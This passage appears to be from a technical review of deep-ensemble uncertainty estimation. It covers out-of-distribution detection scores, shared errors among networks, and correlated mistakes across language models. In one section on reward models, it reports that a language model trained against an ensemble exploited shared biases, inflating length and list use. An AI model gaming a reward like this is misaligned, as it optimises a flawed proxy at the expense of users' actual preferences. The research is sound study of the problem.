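Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so the scores (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give the same probabilities. Energy also depends on the overall level of the scores, so it differs by 10 between the two. This level tends to be lower for unfamiliar images.

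The table shows each score's AUROC. iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-O contains unfamiliar images selected because a trained ResNet classified them with high confidence.

| Score | Average of nine collections | iNaturalist | Textures | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy | 0.860 | 0.896 | 0.887 | 0.765 |
| One network, Energy | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.771 |
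| Ensemble, average of members' entropies | 0.881 | 0.917 | 0.912 | 0.786 |
| Ensemble, entropy of averaged prediction | 0.882 | 0.911 | 0.919 | 0.792 |
| Ensemble, mutual-information score | 0.835 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.794 |
| Ensemble, average Energy | 0.902 | 0.924 | 0.946 | 0.786 |

The mutual-information score, which measures only disagreement, did worse on average than the entropy of a single network. Adding disagreement to the average of the members' entropies, which gives the entropy of the averaged prediction, made little difference. On average, one network with the Energy score beat five networks with any of the entropy-based scores, so choosing a better score can matter more than training more networks.

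Disagreement fails here because members that are individually unsure cannot disagree strongly. With two classes, entropy can't exceed 0.693 nats. If the members' own entropies average 0.6, the mutual-information score can be at most 0.093, while an average of 0.1 allows up to 0.593. The limit is looser with 200 classes, but many unfamiliar images still made every member unsure, so their predictions had high entropy and low disagreement.

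Xia and Bouganis offer a different explanation for why ensembles detect unfamiliar images better than single networks. Each network misses some of these images, but different networks miss different ones. Averaging their scores cancels part of these errors, just as averaging their predictions improves accuracy. In this account, diversity helps by improving the average.

ImageNet-O images tend to make networks confident, so a single member's uncertainty is a weak warning sign, but different members may be confident about different classes. The mutual-information score, which measures this disagreement, had the highest AUROC on ImageNet-O, although it led the entropy of the averaged prediction by only 0.002. On textures, a score that included disagreement also did slightly better than the members' own entropies alone. Disagreement therefore seems to help most when networks are confident and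 contradict each other.

### Detection varies between runs

Two training runs with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of DenseNet-121, an image classifier, on ImageNet with different seeds. Their accuracies ranged only from 74.25% to 74.46%. But when the researchers used RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of a network's internal features before scoring an image, the share of unfamiliar iNaturalist images that the networks missed ranged from 46.6% to 84.7%.

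Other methods varied less. The miss rate ranged from 52.9% to 60.9% with Energy and from 55.7% to 61.0% with the highest class probability. Which method looked best still depended on the training run. On one network, Energy missed 53.3% of the images and RankFeat 84.7%, while on another, Energy missed 60.9% and RankFeat 46.6%. Comparing detection methods on only one training run can therefore give the wrong ranking.

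Averaging networks reduced both the miss rate and the variation, though the reported drop in variation is partly an artefact. To test groups of four networks, Fang and colleagues drew three random groups from only five networks. Any two different groups of four therefore share three networks, so their results would be similar even if averaging did nothing to stabilise detection.

Fang and colleagues attribute the benefit of ensembles to independent runs reaching separate places in the loss landscape. Their evidence is that independent networks detected unfamiliar images better than copies made by randomly changing one trained network. This comparison has the same weakness as the one by Fort's group, because the copies were not trained further.

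They also compared an ensemble of three DenseNets with a single 50-layer ResNet that had about as many weights as the three combined. With Energy, the ensemble missed 49.7% of the iNaturalist images and the ResNet missed 57.1%. With GradNorm, which is based on gradient size, the ResNet generally did better. This doesn't contradict Abe's result, because the ensemble and the ResNet were about the same size but may not have had equal performance.

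### Medicine, genomics and engineering

Recent applied studies find that disagreement can be useful, but that its value depends heavily on the task and the kind of shift.

Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, trained three networks with different seeds to mark brain tumours in MRI scans by classifying each voxel (a 3D pixel). On 271 ordinary scans, averaging the three networks improved calibration but raised the AUROC for detecting misclassified voxels by only 0.004 to 0.009. A single network already detected these errors well, with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.88 across three tumour regions.

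When the researchers degraded the scans with a strong artificial brightness distortion, a single network's average uncertainty rose by about 5%, although its calibration error rose by about 25%. Disagreement between networks rose by 23% under the same distortion and by 31% under strong blurring. The researchers conclude that disagreement is more sensitive than a single network's uncertainty to changes in scan quality.

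The comparison somewhat overstates disagreement's advantage, because disagreement is measured as a variance, which is a squared quantity. A 23% rise in variance corresponds to a rise of only about 11% in the standard deviation, which is still twice the single network's response. The average rise also doesn't show how many individual scans would cross a threshold, since disagreement may vary by more than that among ordinary scans. While disagreement rose, the AUROC for locating errors within a scan fell from about 0.87 to 0.86.

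In genomics, ensembles did not have the best signal. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, trained networks to predict which proteins bind to human RNA and then applied them to eight coronavirus genomes. They used the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities as the score:

| Method | AUROC, viral against human sequences | Viral sequences above the threshold |
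|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 0.84 | 26% |
| Bayesian network | 0.87 | 35% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.89 | 41% |

The threshold was the score that 95% of human sequences fell below. The ensemble's median score was 0.002 on human sequences and 0.15 on viral ones, but about three quarters of the viral sequences scored below the threshold because some human sequences also had high scores. No binding data exist for these viruses, so it is unknown whether the predictions for the missed sequences were wrong.

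Saran and colleagues also found a more troubling failure when they added many examples of two proteins to the training data, which left a third comparatively rare. The ensemble's uncertainty fell for all three proteins in every repetition, whereas with the other two methods uncertainty rose for the rare protein, as it should. In a separate task, when they cut the number of training examples of one cell type from 2,673 to 587, the ensemble's uncertainty about that type roughly doubled, while the Bayesian network's rose almost fiftyfold.

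In one engineering study, the size of the shift from the training data made a large difference. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to predict the air pressure and friction on a car's surface, replacing a slow physical simulation. They trained the networks only on fastbacks, cars whose roof slopes down to the tail, then tested them on notchbacks, which have a similar rear, and estate cars, which have a much blunter one.

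The ensemble's disagreement, averaged over a car's surface, separated estate cars from fastbacks with an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.650 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.719 for a Gaussian-process method. For notchbacks, the ensemble's AUROC was only 0.562, with an uncertainty interval that included 0.5, so it may be no better than chance. This weak detection did little harm, because the ensemble's pressure error was only 3.7% higher on notchbacks than on fastbacks.

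On estate cars, the pressure error rose by 35%, but disagreement rose by only 11%. Disagreement can therefore identify a car as unfamiliar and still understate how much worse the prediction has become. It was already too small on fastbacks, where ranges that should have contained 95% of the true values contained only 68%. Tangsali and colleagues had to multiply the standard deviations by 2.6 to 3.4, after which the ranges contained about 95% of the true values for all three body styles.

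These networks predict physical quantities without a confidence score, so disagreement can be useful without outperforming one. This is a practical reason to use ensembles for regression, which predicts numbers instead of classes. However, when the researchers ranked cars by uncertainty and estimated the error that would remain if the most uncertain ones were sent back to the simulator, that error fell only modestly faster than it would have without the ranking.

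### A cheap substitute with almost no disagreement

Because ensembles are expensive, researchers have looked for ways to get several members from one network. BatchEnsemble, which Wen and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives all members the same weight matrix W in each layer and lets each member rescale its rows and columns:

W_m = W ∘ (r_m s_mᵀ).

Here r_m and s_m are two short lists of numbers specific to member m, and ∘ means multiplying matching entries. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights, but a BatchEnsemble with four members needs 266,240, which is less than 2% more than a single network.

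Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared it with other methods using 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers from SVHN as unfamiliar inputs. They measured disagreement by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Disagreement, CIFAR-10 | Disagreement, SVHN | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | – | – | 0.893 |
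| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.888 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.037 | 0.277 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble's members barely disagreed, and the method did no better than one ordinary network. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, its members gave almost identical answers, and their weight vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1. Zamyatin and colleagues caution that Wen's group reported better results with larger networks and much longer training, and that nobody had measured how much the members disagreed in those experiments.

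More disagreement does not necessarily mean better detection. In the table, Monte Carlo dropout produced twelve times as much disagreement on SVHN as BatchEnsemble, but its AUROC was no higher. The deep ensemble's disagreement rose about 7.5-fold from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, but a single network's entropy rose almost as steeply, from 0.073 to 0.480. A large rise in disagreement on SVHN, like the one Fort's group found, is therefore weak evidence that disagreement adds information beyond a single network's entropy.

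Other methods reduce computation by saving several snapshots from one training run or sharing most layers between ensemble members. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that sharing weights tends to limit diversity in all of them. Another approach uses one network and measures how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data. According to their survey, one such method, SNGP, matches a deep ensemble's calibration and detection with little more computation than a single network, although the reliability of such methods can depend on the architecture and training choices.

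### How many members are needed

For better predictions, a handful of networks is usually enough. Ovadia and colleagues found that enlarging an ensemble to as many as 50 members kept helping on CIFAR-10, but that five gave most of the benefit. The miss rates on iNaturalist from Fang's experiments show how quickly the gains can shrink:

| Detection method | 1 network | 2 networks | 3 networks | 4 networks |
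|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 58.4% | 54.7% | 53.6% | 53.4% |
| Energy | 55.3% | 51.3% | 49.6% | 49.2% |
| RankFeat | 63.1% | 49.2% | 45.8% | 40.9% |

With the first two methods, the fourth network made almost no difference. RankFeat, which varied most between runs, was still improving.

Measuring disagreement on an individual input takes more members. If their predictions follow a normal distribution, the relative error of the estimated standard deviation is about

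1 / √(2(M − 1)).

The relative sampling error in measured disagreement is 35% for five ensemble members, 24% for ten and 10% for fifty. Five members are therefore enough to identify an input with ten times the usual disagreement, but not to reliably rank two inputs with similar disagreement.

Counting votes is even rougher. If 10% of all possible runs would give an input a different label from the rest, five members agree unanimously 59% of the time, ten members 35% of the time, and fifty members about 0.5% of the time. Five networks can therefore agree even when a fair number of other runs would disagree. Vote counts also miss errors that every run makes in the same way.

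## When all members make the same mistake

Disagreement can reveal an error only if at least one network gives a different answer. Suppose two networks sort inputs into two classes, each is wrong on 10% of them, and they disagree on 10%. With only two classes, networks that are both wrong always give the same label, so the earlier formula for overlapping errors gives

shared error rate = (ε₁ + ε₂ − disagreement rate) / 2 = (10% + 10% − 10%) / 2 = 5%.

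Half of each network's errors therefore cause no disagreement. This holds at any error rate, as long as the disagreement rate equals the error rate, which is often roughly true. With more than two classes, the fraction can be less than half.

A single pair of networks doesn't show whether more members would help. Both situations in this table produce an error rate of 10% and a disagreement rate of 10%:

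| How the errors arise | Two networks both wrong | Ten networks all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each run has a 50% chance of error on 20% of the inputs | 5% | 0.02% |
| Every run is wrong on 3.75% of the inputs, and each has a 20% chance of error on another 31.25% | 5% | 3.75% |

If every run misclassifies an input, adding more runs will not reveal the error. Meding's group found such inputs when comparing image classifiers on ImageNet.

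### Questions the training data cannot settle

Young constructed an example in which agreement between networks gives no information about how much they have learned. The input is either 0 or 1, and a fair coin toss decides a hidden bit. At input 0, the labels are random regardless of the hidden bit. At input 1, the label equals the hidden bit. All the training examples have input 0, and the task is to predict the label at input 1.

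The best possible prediction is 50–50, with an uncertainty of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. This uncertainty is epistemic, because anyone who knew the hidden bit would know the label. One example at input 1 removes it, but no number of examples at input 0 reduces it. Similarly, if something irrelevant in adults decides how children react to a drug, adding more adults to an adults-only trial doesn't help predict children's reactions, but adding a few children would.

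Two common ways of describing epistemic uncertainty conflict in this example. Under the mutual-information measure, applied to the hidden bit, all of the uncertainty is epistemic. But epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that more training data would remove, and here more data would remove none of it.

In a noisy version, the label at input 1 matches the hidden bit 90% of the time, and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats. In an ideal ensemble, half the members would give label 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, so the mutual-information score would equal this value. But Young proved that if there is a single best prediction and training brings every member to it, disagreement falls to zero while the epistemic uncertainty stays the same. Here the best prediction is again 50–50. In an experiment with eight small networks, the mutual-information score fell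 from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training.

The theorem's assumptions don't fit ordinary deep ensembles well. Members can learn the best prediction at input 1 only if training scores their predictions there. The theorem covers networks that train on many separate tasks, each with its own hidden bit, and learn to answer a question about each task. An ordinary ensemble trains on one data set, and if that contains no examples at input 1, the loss doesn't push the members towards 50–50 or any other answer there. The result is more relevant to models that pick up a new task from examples in their input, which Young also mentions.

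Having no relevant data at all is also an extreme case. In the version without noise, if one training example in 1,000 has input 1, on average about 90% of the uncertainty remains after 100 examples, but less than 1% remains after 5,000. For rare kinds of input, the uncertainty left by an ordinary data set may be closer to 90%.

For ensembles trained on one data set, Young returns to the linear model in which leftover initial weights cause all the disagreement. If the data contain no noise, the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and the user gives the initial weights a standard deviation of α, then

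ensemble variance / correct Bayesian variance = (α/τ)².

The ensemble's variance is 1% of the correct value when α is a tenth of τ, and four times the correct value when α is twice τ.

However, the factor is the same for every input, so in this linear case the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly, even though the amount of disagreement is meaningless as a measure of uncertainty. A disagreement threshold that 95% of familiar inputs fall below would flag the same inputs for any α above zero. Real ensembles, with limited training and weight decay, fall somewhere between the two theorems, so their rankings aren't guaranteed to be correct.

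*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined an ensemble that predicts a robot's movements and whose members share many of their layers. Replacing these members with separately trained networks roughly halved the ensemble's overconfidence. But for predictions 100 steps ahead, the separately trained ensemble was still overconfident by a factor of 5.2, and ranges that should have contained 68% of the outcomes contained only 15%.

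### Choosing the spread in advance

If the initial weights determine the spread, one can try to choose them well. In the linear model, setting α equal to τ makes the ensemble's variance exactly right. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a version of this idea for neural networks. Each member is the sum of two functions:

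f_m(x) = g_m(x) + p_m(x).

The function p_m is a fixed random network. Only g_m is trained, on a slightly noisy copy of the data and with a penalty that keeps it simple.

In the earlier linear model, the only training input is (1, 0), with a target of 1. If p_m has the weights (0.5, −0.3), then, leaving aside the noise and the penalty, g_m learns to add 0.5 to the first weight and does not change the second. This member then predicts −0.3 for the input (0, 1), while another might predict 0.8. Ordinary weight decay would gradually pull both predictions towards zero, removing the disagreement. Here the penalty applies only to the learned part, so the disagreement remains.

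For linear regression with normally distributed noise and weights, Osband and colleagues proved that this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of weights that remain plausible given the data. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, but in their experiments ensembles with random priors gave significantly better uncertainty estimates than ensembles without them.

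Random priors would also make the members disagree at input 1 in the hidden-bit example. Someone still has to choose the priors' scale, and for an image classifier there is no obvious right value. Random priors also can't represent possibilities outside the model. If the true relationship is a curve and every member is a straight line, with enough data all the members settle on nearly the same line, so they agree closely even where that line is far from the curve.

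### Disagreement in larger networks

Members also tend to disagree less as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse and first demonstrated it by grouping networks. The variance between averages of M independent networks' predictions is only 1/M of the variance between single networks' predictions. Kirsch divided 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into groups of up to twelve. As the groups grew, they disagreed less about photographs of house numbers, and their disagreement became slightly worse at separating these photographs from CIFAR-10 images. This happened because averaging hid the differences between networks in the same group, even though the networks had learned nothing new about house numbers.

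Kirsch suspects that a single wide network works like an average of many smaller ones. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, widening the networks hardly changed their accuracy but reduced their disagreement on both digits and pictures of clothing. The wider ensembles were still slightly better at telling clothing from digits, because disagreement had fallen on the digits as well, so less disagreement does not necessarily make detection worse.

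To look for the hidden differences, Kirsch searched a single wide network for ten parts that could each classify digits but differed as much as possible. These parts disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. But the search selected for disagreement, so its success is weak evidence that the full network averages such parts. The original network's entropy also detected clothing better than the entropy of the ten parts combined. Kirsch presents the explanation as a hypothesis that these experiments don't prove.

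The same paper points to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which all runs supposedly converge to the same function. The formula from Kobayashi's group shows that they do so only if the random initial output is zero.

*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also found that members disagree less as networks grow, and proposed pulling each member slightly towards a different class. The pull keeps members apart except where there is enough data to overcome it. The method restored the expected behaviour without reducing accuracy, but only in small fully connected networks.

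Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, worked out what the spread measures in a simpler kind of model. A random-feature model has a random first layer that never changes, and training adjusts only the output weights. These start at zero, so the leftover initial weights in Young's theorem play no part, and members differ only in their random features. If each member has more features than there are training examples, the average of infinitely many members is identical to one infinitely wide model. It follows that

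ensemble variance = average of (member's prediction − infinitely wide model's prediction)².

The variance thus measures how much a prediction would change if the model were wider, not how far the infinitely wide model is from the truth. Suppose that model predicts 3 for an input whose true value is 5, and the members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance is 0.01, but the squared error of the average is 4.

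In the special case where the features follow a normal distribution, the ensemble's variance is proportional to the posterior variance of a standard Bayesian method. Dern and colleagues found large departures from this proportionality with the ReLU features common in neural networks. Their theory supports Abe's finding that ensemble members disagree mostly where a bigger network would do better.

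The most informative measurements on language models come from Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and some of its loss is unavoidable because the text could continue in several ways. They split the rest of the loss into two parts:

average member's loss − unavoidable loss = spread + (ensemble's loss − unavoidable loss).

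The spread of the members' predictions is the amount by which averaging them reduces the error, and it is zero if they all agree. The rest of the members' average error remains after averaging and can't be detected from their disagreement.

Both parts shrink as models grow, but the spread shrinks more slowly. In one family of models trained on web text, the fitted curves imply that making the models ten times larger cuts the spread by about 31% and the remaining error by about 42%. So larger models disagree less, but their disagreement accounts for a growing share of the remaining error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found this trend in all six series of models they fitted. Its strength is uncertain because nobody knows the unavoidable loss exactly, and for some plausible values of that loss the share grows only slowly.

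They also found that in larger models, spread was better than a single model's entropy at identifying the passages where the model had most left to learn. This result is more encouraging than those for image classifiers. But they estimated what was left to learn by comparing the members with another language model, so the test can't detect errors that the other model shares with the members.

### Members with a common origin

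Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so people often build an ensemble by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model. These copies inherit the pretrained model's errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the effect by training small language models together at first, then continuing with different data orders. According to their fitted curve, the spread between models is about 63% smaller than between fully independent runs if they separate halfway through training, and about 82% smaller if they separate with 10% of training left. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, reduced the spread by a further factor of two to four.

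Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied the consequences for reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would probably like them. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned every copy five times. The 25 reward models of each size had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time on both tasks where this was measured.

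On a summarisation task, a language model wrote many candidate summaries and the reward models chose the best one. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one from the same language model:

| Reward models making the choice | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models that differ only in fine-tuning seed | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

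Different pretraining seeds more than doubled the gain from averaging. The seed also determined which sample of the pretraining text each copy saw, so some of the extra variety came from the data.

Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to earn high scores from such an ensemble, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. In the summarisation task, its outputs doubled in length. When the model was rewarded for factual consistency, its summaries instead became short and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes.

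Optimisation makes shared errors especially harmful. If only one of five reward models overrates an answer, the average score stays moderate. If all five overrate it, the average is high, and training pushes the language model to produce more answers like it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the members share a bias, the trained model converges to the behaviour that is best for the biased average reward. Adding more members with the same bias doesn't change that.

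Evaluation can suffer from the same problem. The larger reward model used to judge the summaries was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, they found more cases where further training had made the answers worse.

### Different language models with the same wrong answers

Models from different companies might seem a better source of independent opinions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

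| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, as did models with the same architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer appear to share an error. Such questions make up a larger part of the apparent errors of accurate models.

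Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, this inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because wrong answers that matched the grader's counted as correct.

Different language models also make the same mistakes. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed on 160 of about 12,000 questions, and on some of these they all chose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. This gap overstates the harm from shared errors, since the vote also gave equal weight to weaker models. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so the correct answer was often outvoted.

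Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how much it helps to pair models from different families. They used 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion weights and asked whether pairs of models would both accept the same false claim. If the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

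When both error rates are 10%, this becomes 1% + 9% × ρ. The example at the start of this section has 5% shared errors, so its correlation is 0.44.

Using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%), and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher (8.9% versus 8.4%). The formula helps explain why, since at error rates of 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 only reduces shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Lowering both error rates to 8% has the same effect, so a more accurate second model can help as much as a more independent one.

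### Training the members differently

Changing the training data and objective does much more than changing the seed. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, paired an ordinary 50-layer ResNet with other image classifiers and measured how often exactly one of the two was right on ImageNet. Together with the accuracies, this gives the share of images on which both were wrong:

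| Second network | Its accuracy | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same recipe, new seed | 76.2% | 8.5% | 19.6% | 77.3% |
| Same design, heavy dropout | 74.5% | 10.6% | 19.4% | 76.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, a different architecture | 76.9% | 11.4% | 17.8% | 78.7% |
| CLIP-S, final layer trained on ImageNet | 75.7% | 16.9% | 15.6% | 80.4% |
| ALIGN, no training on ImageNet labels | 75.5% | 23.0% | 12.7% | 83.4% |
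| CLIP-S, no training on ImageNet labels | 63.3% | 26.8% | 16.9% | 78.0% |

CLIP and ALIGN learned to match images with captions, using large collections of pictures from other sources. When a network was paired with ALIGN, both were wrong on about a third fewer images than two runs of the same recipe. They still failed together about twice as often as the roughly 6% expected if their errors were independent. On some of these images, the networks may have given different wrong labels, so their disagreement would still have served as a warning.

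Among the differently trained networks, CLIP-S did better on human-made objects, and the ResNet did better on animals and other natural subjects. Networks with different architectures were also more confident on different images, but those images did not divide clearly by subject.

More disagreement can also just mean that one network is worse. Heavy dropout increased the share of images on which exactly one network was right, but it barely reduced the shared errors, and the pair was less accurate than a pair of ordinary runs. The version of CLIP-S without ImageNet training produced the most one-sided errors in the table, but it shared more errors with the ResNet than the more accurate version did. It still improved the pair slightly, although it was 13 percentage points less accurate than the ResNet. A weaker member can be useful if its training was different enough, but a system that relies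 on it alone would make many more mistakes.

Rewarding disagreement directly during training has a similar drawback. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained their language models with such a reward, the spread increased at every model size, but the individual models became worse, which cancelled most of the benefit.

Some shared errors can be found without making the members more varied. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. In the models' written answers, this test exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both accepted, after a correction for their tendency to say yes. The test can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because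 their answers are consistent.

A detector trained on the models' internal activity can also look for these consistent errors. Among claims that both models accepted, it ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time when trained on the same kind of data. On new data sets, this fell to 64–66%.
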